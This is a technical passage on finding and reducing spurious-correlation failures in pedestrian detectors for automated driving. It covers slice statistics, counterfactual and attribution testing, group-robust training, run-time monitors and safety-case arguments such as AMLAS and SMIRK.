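With 40 yes-or-no attributes, the numbers of pairs and triples, and of the cells in their tables, are

$$\binom{40}{2}=780,\quad 780\times2^2=3{,}120;\qquad \binom{40}{3}=9{,}880,\quad 9{,}880\times2^3=79{,}040.$$

A computer can count the examples in each cell quickly. Finding enough examples is harder. If a detector misses a share $p$ of the people in a slice, the probability of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

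$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A slice with 300 examples and no misses supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. One miss would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

If every attribute applied to half of all pedestrians, independently of the others, a test set of 1,200 pedestrians would contain about 300 for each of the four combinations of any two attributes. But if two independent attributes each apply to 5% of pedestrians, only one person in 400 has both, and the team needs about 120,000 pedestrians to get 300 examples. For three such attributes, it needs 2.4 million. In the worked example, half-hidden people away from crossings make up 2% of pedestrians, so the test set would need 15,000 pedestrians instead of 2,000 to include 300 of them.

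The examples also have to be independent. A camera that records ten frames per second takes 300 pictures of the same person in half a minute. Suppose the 300 examples show ten people in 30 frames each, and the detector either finds or misses each person in all 30 frames. The test then contains only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Engineers should therefore count separate encounters rather than frames.

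### Searching for slices with many errors

*Slice discovery* starts from the network's errors and looks for a description that many of them share. Grouping all the missed pedestrians would give a slice with a 100% miss rate, but it would not help a developer decide what to record or change.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, use a general-purpose model to supply the missing labels. The researchers, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, cut each pedestrian out of the street images and discarded the smallest. CLIP then labelled each crop by age, sex, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. They checked 60 samples per attribute by hand and used a search program called SliceLine to examine single attributes and pairs. It ranks each slice $S$ of a dataset $D$ by

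$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\frac{e_S-e_D}{e_D}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|},$$

where $e_S$ and $e_D$ are the error rates in the slice and in the whole dataset, and $|S|$ and $|D|$ are their sizes. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.95.

A segmentation network tested on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, did worst on the slice of adults with dark skin. This slice contained 690 people and had an estimated error rate of 10.5%, compared with about 1.5% overall. A detector tested on BDD100k, another driving collection, did worst on people who were partly hidden but not blurred, with an estimated error rate of 22.1%, compared with 5.7% overall.

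Label noise makes the skin-colour result uncertain. In the hand-checked Cityscapes samples, only about 55% of CLIP's "dark" labels were correct, compared with 95% of its "white" labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for such mistakes with

$$e_S\approx\frac{q_0\,e_1-(1-q_1)\,e_0}{q_1+q_0-1},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the error rates among people with and without the label, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of those two groups that CLIP labelled correctly. With $q_1=0.55$ and $q_0=0.95$, for example, observed error rates of 3.5% and 1% give a corrected rate of about 5.8% for dark-skinned people.

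The correction worked fairly well on portraits of celebrities, which had true labels. According to those labels, a classifier failed to report "person" for 69% of women wearing hats. The estimate was 38% with CLIP's labels and 61% after the correction. But the formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the network under test, and the researchers found that this is not always true. In poor light, CLIP might label a person's skin "dark" and the segmentation network might also miss the person's outline. The slice would then partly reflect lighting. Li and colleagues, who used human labels, found almost equal miss rates for lighter and darker skin, although they tested different networks on different images.

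The method, as Gannamaneni and colleagues ran it, could not have found the reliance on stripes, because none of their attributes described the surroundings and they gave CLIP only the cropped pedestrian. They acknowledge that their search is limited to predefined attributes. They also left out false alarms, because describing everything a detector might mistake for a person would mean listing most other objects.

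Other methods need no list of attributes. They group images that a network represents in similar ways and look for groups with many errors. The images in such a group could share an unlisted feature, but developers may be unable to tell which one. On the celebrity portraits, the top group from a method called DOMINO contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, and one of the automatic descriptions of that group was "a photo of the vocalist person".

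*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches with whole sentences instead. A language model proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits them. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. The researchers tested it on detector errors in everyday photographs, faces and KITTI's driving images. On average, 73% of the ten best-fitting examples for a slice actually belonged to it, compared with 63% for the next-best method, which combines single-word tags.

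Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 62% on their own, while those derived from the dataset scored 21%. The method therefore does best on widely known difficulties, such as bicycles at night. A correlation created by one company's choice of routes is more likely to appear only in the data.

### False discoveries

A search through thousands of slices will find some that look bad by chance. If a detector had no weak slices and engineers tested each of the 3,120 pair cells at the usual 5% significance level, about 156 would appear weak. For triples, the figure would be about 3,950.

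Suppose the average miss rate is 2% and a slice of 50 people contains 4 misses, where 1 would be expected. The probability of four or more misses by chance is 1.8%, which looks convincing for a single slice. But among 3,120 slices of that size, about 55 would look at least as bad by chance. The evidence is much stronger for the pedestrians away from crossings, with 40 misses among 200 people where 4 would be expected. The probability of that happening by chance is about $10^{-27}$, so the finding would hold after any reasonable correction for the number of slices.

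The strictest common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which sets the threshold for each pair cell at 0.0016%. It prevents most false discoveries but also rejects many real weaknesses in small slices. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and keeps the first $k$ slices. With $q=0.05$, on average no more than 5% of the findings are false if the tests are independent. Slices share pedestrians, so their tests are not fully independent, and confirming the findings on new recordings is safer. If a team takes the 20 worst slices to new recordings and tests each at 5%, it should expect at most one to pass by chance.

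Searching fewer, better-chosen slices also helps. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the tag-based method returned 3,666 slices, 36% of which matched a weakness that experts had defined. Their method returned 102 slices, 74% of which matched, and found 90% of the weaknesses that experts had defined, compared with 71% for the tag-based method. A developer would have had to discard about 2,300 irrelevant slices with the tag-based method and 27 with theirs. A language model judged the matches, so the percentages are approximate.

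A weakness can also go unnoticed by chance. About one in twenty slices with a true miss rate of 1% will show no misses in 300 trials, so a team that checks hundreds of slices should not treat every clean result as proof that there is no weakness.

### Changing one feature at a time

A slice shows that errors and a feature occur together. To find out whether the feature affects the output, engineers can run a *counterfactual test*, in which they change only that feature. Removing cars from street photographs, which changed how a network labelled the sidewalk, was one such test.

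For the detector in the worked example, erasing the stripes under a half-hidden person would lower the score from 0.92 to 0.12, so one image would be enough to show the effect. A weaker dependence requires many pairs of images. Suppose engineers erase the stripes in 300 images, and the detector loses 12 people it had found but finds 2 it had missed. If the stripes made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would be

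$$2\times\frac{1+14+91}{2^{14}}\approx1.3\%.$$

Pairing each image with its edited version makes the test much more sensitive. If the detector missed 30 people in one set of 300 images and 40 in an unrelated set of 300, the difference would be well within the range of chance.

Engineers can also generate test images. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) describes a method, developed at Bosch and the University of Tübingen, in which software cuts a car out of a photograph, redraws it in a chosen colour, rotates and resizes it, and paints a new background around it. One detector labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach "bus" in all 16 versions of the scene. With a larger image of the car, the detector was correct in 13 of the 16. It also labelled a purple coupé "suitcase" in all 16 versions at one angle and "car" in all 16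 after a further rotation of ten degrees. Recorded data would hardly ever contain enough examples to reveal such narrow errors, but some of them are unlikely to matter because few cars will encounter those scenes.

The artificial images may cause some of the errors. On plain backgrounds, five detectors had average error rates of 7% to 59%, which is high for pictures of a single unobstructed car. The differences between detectors are better evidence that some errors come from the detectors themselves. For one combination of size, angle and background, one detector labelled the car an aeroplane every time, while two others were wrong in 4% and 0% of cases. A defect in the images alone would probably have affected all three.

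The Bosch method handles only one object at a time, so it cannot test whether a detector finds a pedestrian behind a parked car. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) extends the approach to whole street scenes. In the difficult scenes with two cars, a detector with a leading score on standard benchmarks did worse than two other detectors.

Editing a test image can change more than engineers intend. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that replacing the backgrounds of photographs with a solid colour increased misses by 13% on average across five detectors, while smooth random noise increased them by 32%. Both backgrounds remove the scene, so the difference must come from the detectors reacting to the pattern itself. A test that erases stripes therefore needs a control in which engineers repaint a similar area of plain road. Even a well-controlled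 test covers only the feature that engineers chose to change.

### Where the network looks

*Attribution maps* can help engineers choose which feature to change. They colour each part of an image by its influence on the output. In the simplest version, the influence of pixel $x_i$ on a score $s$ is the gradient $\partial s/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlighted the stripes, an engineer could test the effect of changing them, even if nobody had put them on a list.

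Tests with planted shortcuts give reason for caution about explanation maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used medical X-rays and dog photographs, not road scenes. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that each trained network relied on the planted cue, they added it to other images and checked that the prediction switched to that class. The maps revealed visible cues such as the tag when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective for background blur. They also wrongly suggested that sound networks relied on spurious cues.

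Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network for use. None of the explanation methods helped participants identify the faulty networks unless the researchers had told them about possible false cues. Even then, attribution maps did not help. The only effective method measured the influence of concepts that the user had named in advance, and it worked only for visible cues. Attribution maps are therefore least reliable when nobody suspects the cue, which is when developers most need them.

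When the detector misses someone away from a crossing, the image contains no crossing stripes for a map to highlight. Engineers would have to look at maps for people it detected on crossings, but they have little reason to investigate correct detections.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to parts of the training images instead. They first measure how similarly a test image $z$ and a training image $z'$ would change the network's parameters:

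$$S(z',z)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(z'),\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)\big).$$

Bacha and George then map which pixels of the training image most affect $S$. The method revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional maps did not expose. If a detector missed a pedestrian, the method might highlight the crossings in the training images, but they tested it on image classifiers, not pedestrian detectors.

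People can also misjudge a correct map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that users may call a map "bad" because it highlights a shortcut instead of the object they expected. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) warns that a map can also highlight the object even though the network relies on its surroundings. Overlapping cues, such as background texture and a colour cast, are hard to separate by eye. SpRAy, a method described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, can help by grouping many maps from deeper layers of the network, where such cues are easier to separate.

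Most analyses also examine maps one image at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by influence and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between networks across a whole dataset, which reduces the risk of choosing a few striking pictures. But reading a causal answer into a method that does not provide one is a mistake, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. If a map highlights the stripes, engineers still need to erase them and measure the effect.

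### Why a slice is not yet a cause

People in a weak slice may differ from others in several ways. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, examined this problem with 24,424 appearances of simulated pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. A segmentation network did worst on two of the simulator's pedestrian figures, numbers 9 and 23. The researchers matched each appearance of these figures with one of a better-recognised figure at a similar distance, with similar visibility, size and position in the image. They then compared the average IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines:

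| Better-recognised figure | Gap to figure 9 | After matching | Gap to figure 23 | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Before matching, performance on the two figures looked equally weak. Matching removed most of the gap for figure 9, because that figure had appeared in more difficult positions. The gap for figure 23 grew slightly, so its appearance probably caused the errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that generating more images of figure 23 could help, but that generating more of figure 9 would be inefficient.

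Matching can account only for recorded attributes. In a real dataset, people away from crossings might also be farther from street lamps. Without a label for lighting, the gap would remain after matching and suggest the wrong cause. The simulator study also excluded pedestrians the network missed completely, so its results can explain differences in outline quality but not in miss rates.

### Returning findings to the hazard list

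A confirmed finding can go into the correlation entry described earlier. The evidence field should give the number of separate encounters, the miss rate with its upper bound, and the number of slices the team searched. It should also state whether the finding held on new recordings and whether changing the feature changed the output. For the crossing, the strength of the link comes from the audit, the 20% miss rate from the slice search, and the evidence that the network relies on the stripes from the test that erased them.

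The slice belongs on the list even if its cause is still unknown. People away from crossings are in danger whether the detector misses them because it relies on the stripes or because the lighting is poor. The team can record "cause not established" and restrict where the system operates while it investigates. But it should not choose new training data yet, because daytime recordings without crossings would do little if the real problem is dim light.

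Each finding also gives the team a new attribute to label, so later audits can include it. Sahu and Carlan recommend adding newly found weak cases to the test set and repeating the search with a different measure. The enlarged test set has a higher proportion of difficult cases than real traffic, so its average miss rate no longer estimates performance on the road. The team therefore needs a separate, representative test set. It also has to repeat the tests after retraining, since the retrained network may rely on different cues.

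## Reducing the risk and arguing that what remains is acceptable

A hazard entry names a correlation and the person who can address it. That person needs to know what the detector must achieve, which recordings or training methods would help, and how to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the car.

### From a hazard entry to a data requirement

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) applies these steps to a self-driving car approaching a crossing. It starts with the requirement that the vehicle must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives requirements on the detector from that. When the car is 50 m away, the detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in no more than one frame in five, and it must locate each person to within 50 cm.

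They say a car that slows by 20 km/h per second needs 50 m to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. Braking at that rate takes three seconds but only 25 m, because the average speed is 30 km/h. The requirement therefore leaves another 25 m, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, for the system to react.

Fourteen data requirements follow, grouped by whether they make the data relevant, complete, accurate or balanced. Because of the 50 cm limit, for example, every labelled box must contain the whole person. If a box cut off an outstretched arm, a detector could match the box and still break the limit.

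Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public collection of street recordings, against the list and found that it failed several requirements. The car was meant for British roads, but JAAD has no British recordings and no fog, and most of its pedestrians are much closer than 50 m. A detector trained on it missed 29% of people at least 50 pixels tall and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels tall, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates.

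None of the fourteen requirements calls for pedestrians away from crossings. To keep the example simple, Gauerhof and colleagues assumed that people cross only at the crossing, so a detector that relied on stripes could satisfy the whole list. The assumption is reasonable within their ODD, but a team extending the system to ordinary streets would have to start again from the vehicle requirement.

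For the braking system in an ordinary city, the same steps might give:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car brakes for a pedestrian in its path |
| Detector | The miss rate for half-hidden pedestrians is below 2%, with or without a crossing in view |
| Training data | Among half-hidden figures away from crossings, pedestrians carry more weight than look-alikes such as signposts |
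| Test data | At least 150 separate encounters with half-hidden pedestrians away from crossings, with no misses |

A simpler rule for the training data would require crossings to appear with the same share of pedestrians as of other things. That would remove the correlation, but a team could follow the rule and make the detector worse. In the worked example, a crossing is present for 1,800 of 2,000 pedestrians and 800 of 8,000 other regions. Recording another 64,000 signposts, bins and similar objects on crossings would bring both shares to 90%. The stripes would then no longer help the detector identify pedestrians, but a half-hidden figure would have only a 0.12 probability of being a pedestrian, whether or not it was on a crossing, so the detector would miss people in both places.

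### Recording or creating the missing examples

The example dataset contains 40 half-hidden pedestrians away from crossings and 288 look-alikes. To push the probability above 0.5, the team needs to add at least 249 of these pedestrians without adding any look-alikes. Ordinary drives on streets without crossings would add both in the same proportion as before, so the team has to select clips that show half-hidden people, stage such scenes, or create the images artificially.

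Gauerhof and colleagues suggest masking parts of pedestrians to produce more half-hidden examples, and warn that synthetic images must look very close to real ones. Editing can also introduce a new false cue. If every pedestrian away from a crossing has been pasted in, the network can learn to identify them by the pasted edges, so the team should paste in signposts and bins the same way. Edited photographs have produced measurable but partial gains. Shetty and colleagues, for example, raised the sidewalk score in scenes without cars from 0.40 to 0.46.

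### Weighting the data and the worst group's loss

Developers can also rebalance the recordings they already have. They divide the examples into groups, here by label and by whether a crossing is in view, and give each group $g$ a weight $w_g$:

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g(i)}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to balance classes, which also work for groups. *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on rare examples. *Upsampling* shows the network those examples more often, which has the same effect on average. *Subsetting* cuts every group to the size of the smallest. In the worked example, the smallest group has 200 members, so subsetting would keep 800 of the 10,000 regions and discard the other 92%.

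Weighting takes little effort and can correct a proportion, but it repeats the same 40 people, so the network doesn't learn what other half-hidden people look like.

Choosing the weights by hand requires knowing which group will do worst. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) makes that choice during training by minimising the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\,\big|\,g\big].$$

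In practice, the training procedure gives more weight to groups with higher losses, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes. The worked example shows what changes:

| Detector | Misses away from crossings | False alarms on crossings | False alarms elsewhere | Worst-group error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the crossing | 20% | 4% | 0% | 20% | 0.72% |
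| Ignores the crossing | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3.2% |

The first detector ranks higher under ordinary training, but the second ranks higher under group DRO. The second raises 288 more false alarms, so a team that adopts it also has to check how often the car would brake for signposts.

The method can fail if a large network memorises the rare group. Its training loss on those 200 pedestrians then falls almost to zero, and the group no longer looks like the worst, although the network still misses similar people in new recordings. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that the inventors of group DRO therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large weights and stopped training early. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that developers tune. For a group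 of 200, this term is six times as large as for a group of 7,200.

### Retraining the last layer

The final layer of a typical classifier combines features from earlier layers. A network may have learned to detect both bodies and stripes but weight the stripes too heavily in the final layer. In *last-layer retraining*, developers keep the earlier layers, reset the final one and train it again on held-back data. This takes far less computation than retraining the whole network, and only the held-back data need group labels.

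Earlier researchers had found that the method improved results on the worst group even when the held-back data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues suspected that the way the last layer converges explained this, but their experiments did not support it. The gains came mainly from better group balance in the held-back data. Retraining the last layer brought no improvement when both sets had the same balance. A carmaker that sets aside a random tenth of its recordings should therefore not expect this method to remove the reliance on stripes.

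One variant, automatic feature reweighting, approximates the balance without group labels. It weights each held-back example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct label. With $\gamma=3$, a pedestrian example with a probability of 0.12 gets about 11 times the weight of one with 0.92.

Last-layer retraining works only if the earlier layers have learned the core cue. In the tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, detectors often produced no usable candidate box for an object on an unfamiliar background. A new final layer could not recover a pedestrian for whom the earlier stages had produced no usable box.

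### What recent comparisons found

Published gains depend heavily on how much the developers know about the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the common methods by the group labels they need. Group DRO needs a label for every training example, last-layer retraining on balanced data needs labels only for a smaller validation set, and some other methods need none. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method, which uses no group labels, is competitive with balanced last-layer retraining and beats it on one text dataset. The method also had the best average accuracy on one of the test datasets, so improving accuracy for the worst group does not always lower average accuracy.

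The *Reproducibility study* tested correction methods under harsher conditions. Most of its datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, and the false cue matched the label in 98% of cases in at least one class. The rarest groups each had eight training images and two validation images. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which software slightly edits images so that the network's answer changes, then adds the edited images to the training set. Group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse than methods that first examine what the network relies on.

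The tiny validation groups also kept the researchers from reliably choosing between versions of a model, because accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A team that cannot measure the worst group well may be unable to tell whether its correction worked. The study also cites earlier benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

Wrong labels are especially dangerous for methods that give difficult examples more weight. If annotators missed a half-hidden pedestrian, a detector that finds her is marked wrong, and the method gives that supposed error extra weight. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) calls label noise concentrated in small groups an overlooked problem and tests methods with up to 60% of the labels in such groups corrupted. A carmaker should therefore check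 the rare group's labels before increasing its weight.

Most of these comparisons involve classifying photographs or text. They are a reason to try the methods on a pedestrian detector, but they don't show how many fewer pedestrians it would miss.

### Adding a second detector

A second detector helps only with the people it finds and the first one misses. Suppose each detector misses 2% of pedestrians on average. If the errors were independent everywhere, both would miss the same person in $0.02^2=0.04\%$ of cases. But in the worked example, all the misses occur away from crossings, where each detector misses 20%. If slice $g$ contains a share $\pi_g$ of pedestrians and the errors are independent within each slice, the joint miss rate is

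$$\sum_g \pi_g\,e_{1g}\,e_{2g}=0.9\cdot0\cdot0+0.1\cdot0.2\cdot0.2=0.4\%,$$

where $e_{1g}$ and $e_{2g}$ are the two detectors' miss rates. This is already ten times the simple estimate, and a shared shortcut can raise it further:

| Relation between the errors | Both miss, away from crossings | Both miss, all pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Independent everywhere | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Independent within each slice | 4% | 0.4% |
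| Both miss exactly the same people | 20% | 2% |

Between the last two cases, the joint rate away from crossings is $4\%+16\%\cdot\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. The team can estimate $\rho$ by running both detectors on the same recordings. Each detector misses 40 of the 200 test pedestrians away from crossings. Both would miss about 8 of the same people if their errors were independent, and the same 40 if they fully shared a shortcut.

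A different type of sensor is more likely than a second camera network trained on the same clips to make errors independent of the first network's. Radar does not detect painted stripes, for instance, but a parked car can hide a person from both radar and cameras.

The benefit also depends on how the system combines the detectors' outputs. If the car brakes when either detector reports a person, the joint miss rates above apply, but the car also brakes for false alarms from either one. If it brakes only when both agree, a miss by either prevents braking. The car then fails to brake for $1-0.8^2=36\%$ of people if each detector independently misses 20% of them. Requiring agreement to avoid unnecessary braking therefore increases the risk to pedestrians.

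### Run-time monitors

A *run-time monitor* checks the perception system while the car is driving and can trigger a warning, a lower speed or a handover to the driver. Many monitors test for unfamiliar images or uncertain outputs, but the missed pedestrian involves neither, because the image shows an ordinary street in good light and the detector gives an 88% probability that no pedestrian is there.

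Improving the detector's confidence scores would not help either. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists as a possible safety requirement that confidence should match the actual chance of being right. The detector in the worked example already meets this requirement perfectly, because 12% of the half-hidden figures away from crossings in its data are pedestrians.

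A monitor could instead flag everything that scores above 0.1. In the example data, it would flag all 328 half-hidden figures away from crossings, 40 of which are people. Emergency braking for every one would be unacceptable, but slowing slightly might be acceptable. The hazard entry specifies the dangerous condition, so the team can limit this milder response to streets with parked cars and no crossing.

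Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested monitors on images from BDD100k. Their monitor learns which combinations of weather, scene, time of day and image quality go with missed objects, and it expresses them as readable rules. They compared it with several others on misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, which occurred in roughly one image in 200:

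| Monitor | Images in which it caught a hazardous miss | Images in which it intervened needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based monitor | 0% | 3% |
| Random choice | 0.15% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 77% |

The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but would have made the driving function almost unusable. The rule-based monitor rarely interfered but caught none of them. Salvi and colleagues argue that few were left for it to catch because they had already excluded the worst conditions. The figures are rough because the test included so few hazardous misses, but a low number of needless interventions is not evidence that a monitor protects anyone.

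### Limits on use and monitoring after release

If neither training nor monitoring lowers the risk enough, the company can narrow the ODD. Salvi and colleagues also used their rules to do this. They found ten typical combinations of conditions and excluded the two in which the detector was unreliable. Both involved city streets and particular image qualities, one on clear nights and the other on overcast days. About 87% of the validation images remained inside the ODD.

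Such a limit works if the car can recognise the excluded condition and seldom meets it. "No crossing in view" is easy to recognise but applies to most of a city, so excluding it would switch the braking system off almost everywhere. A shuttle company could choose a fenced route instead, and a robotaxi company could restrict speed beside rows of parked cars.

After release, engineers can use data from the fleet to find conditions they did not expect. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop, called a data flywheel, in which engineers identify wrong predictions from cars in use, correct the labels, retrain the network and install the new version. They note that carmakers and data companies have built such systems over the past five years.

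Noticing a miss is the hard step, because the system records no box for a person it did not detect. Engineers can save clips in which the driver brakes hard while the detector reports an empty lane, or in which the detector first reports a pedestrian only a few metres ahead. Software can then search the earlier frames for the same person. A fleet that saves clips only when its detector reports a pedestrian would keep collecting examples of people the detector already finds.

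The team also has to check on the road whether the correction works. NHTSA's query into Waymo's school-bus update shows that a remedy's effectiveness can still be in question after it is installed.

### A safety case for a small system

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide patterns for arguments about learned components and a process for producing the evidence. The AMLAS process has six stages:

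1. Define the component's role and the system requirements it has to support.
2. Turn these into safety requirements for the learned component.
3. Derive data requirements and build the datasets.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Integrate it and test the complete system.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. Radar first detects an object that the car could hit within four seconds. A neural network then classifies it from the camera image as a pedestrian or not, and a monitor rejects objects that look unlike the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes all three checks, so the camera can prevent unnecessary braking but doesn't help when the radar misses a pedestrian.

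The ODD covers only rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this narrow ODD, the safety case needed all 34 documents, datasets and other artefacts that AMLAS prescribes.

Borg and colleagues adapted the requirements by Gauerhof and colleagues and made them more specific. The original wording was a "sufficient" range of pedestrians, whereas SMIRK's data had to include every type in the ODD. The team simulated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures, varying speed, angle and distance, and used different figures for training, internal testing and final verification. In the simulator, nothing stands on the road unless someone puts it there, so a network trained only on people can learn the shortcut that any object is a pedestrian. The team had to add images of cylinders to the training data so that the network could tell people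 from simple shapes.

The verification data gave these results:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system produced too many false detections without the monitor, but adding it made the system miss about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 m. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the monitor met every requirement, but the last row of the table supports this only if up to 3% of sequences may have more than one miss. The results section uses that limit, whereas the written requirement allows only 1%.

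Of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added over all distances, 2,546 were of men. The only male figure in the verification data was a construction worker, and the training data contained no construction workers. The monitor had evidently classified some images of this unfamiliar pedestrian as not showing a pedestrian. It had added only 21 misses on the internal test data, which also had no construction workers. These results are a strong argument for verifying a monitor on kinds of people that its developers did not use, and for setting limits for each group as well as for the average.

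When tested as a complete system, SMIRK began braking as soon as it could in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m ahead. The tests do not cover the half-hidden pedestrian from the worked example. SMIRK's "occluded" pedestrians are people partly outside the camera's view, because its ODD contains no parked cars.

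### Burton's four kinds of evidence

SMIRK's case shows how one weak figure can disappear behind a generous limit. Burton's argument structure helps reviewers see what each figure is supposed to support. The system gives certain guarantees, such as detecting each pedestrian within a critical range, as long as stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. Let $\lambda$ be the share of tested inputs, within those assumptions, for which it breaks a guarantee. The system is acceptable if

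$$1-\lambda\ge AC,$$

where $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the minimum share of correct behaviour. Burton combines four kinds of evidence for this claim:

- direct measurements of the failure rate;
- tests of particular weaknesses, including how errors are distributed;
- measurements of how many remaining errors the run-time measures catch;
- design changes, such as new training data or a narrower ODD, made when the other evidence is too weak.

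Suppose a detector must find 97% of pedestrians. The detector that relies on stripes passes on the usual test set, where it finds 98%, but it finds only 80% on streets without crossings. The second kind of evidence would reveal this gap. If a monitor then caught 90% of the misses on those streets, the rate of uncaught misses would fall from 20% to 2%. If it caught only half of them, the rate would fall to 10%.

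Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector lists spurious correlations as a cause of false positives. The crossing example shows that they can also cause misses. Burton notes that effective run-time measures against misses may not exist, in which case the design changes have to provide more of the risk reduction.

A reviewer also needs to know how misses lead to crashes. Salay and colleagues criticise earlier safety cases, including work by Gauerhof and colleagues, for lacking a general way to connect the two. Their own method multiplies limits on how often a dangerous scenario occurs, how often the detector makes the relevant errors in it, and how often those errors cause a crash.

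Salvi and colleagues filled in this structure for stopped cars and obtained

$$0.0022\times0.232\times1\approx0.0005\ \text{per frame}.$$

At ten frames a second, that limit would permit about 18 crashes an hour. The limit is this high because they assumed that every hazardous miss in a single frame leads to a crash, although the original analysis by Salay and colleagues required at least 14 missed frames. The calculation illustrates the method, but it could not justify releasing a car.

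### Hazards that nobody listed

The most serious objection to such safety cases is that they cover only the hazards on the list. If nobody had thought of crossings, the case would contain no requirement for the missing recordings, no separate test and no special monitor, yet every branch of the argument could still have evidence supporting it. Salvi and colleagues make this gap explicit. One branch of their case is the claim that it covers all relevant hazardous misperceptions, and they assume that this is true.

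A safety case can use the measured failure rate to bound the total risk if the test drives match the conditions of use, because the rate includes every miss, whatever its cause. But even when the overall rate is acceptable, the rate on streets without crossings can be much higher.

Another reply is to search for reasons why the argument might be wrong. Salay and colleagues describe a template by Bloomfield and colleagues that emphasises these reasons, called *defeaters*. For example, an engineer can write down "The detector may rely on something that merely accompanies pedestrians" without having thought of stripes. To answer this defeater, the team has to show that it searched the data and tested the network for unlisted cues.

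Teams can also use the overlap between independent reviews to estimate how much they have overlooked, as Borg and colleagues did when they inspected their specifications. This method works poorly for a shortcut that every reviewer misses.

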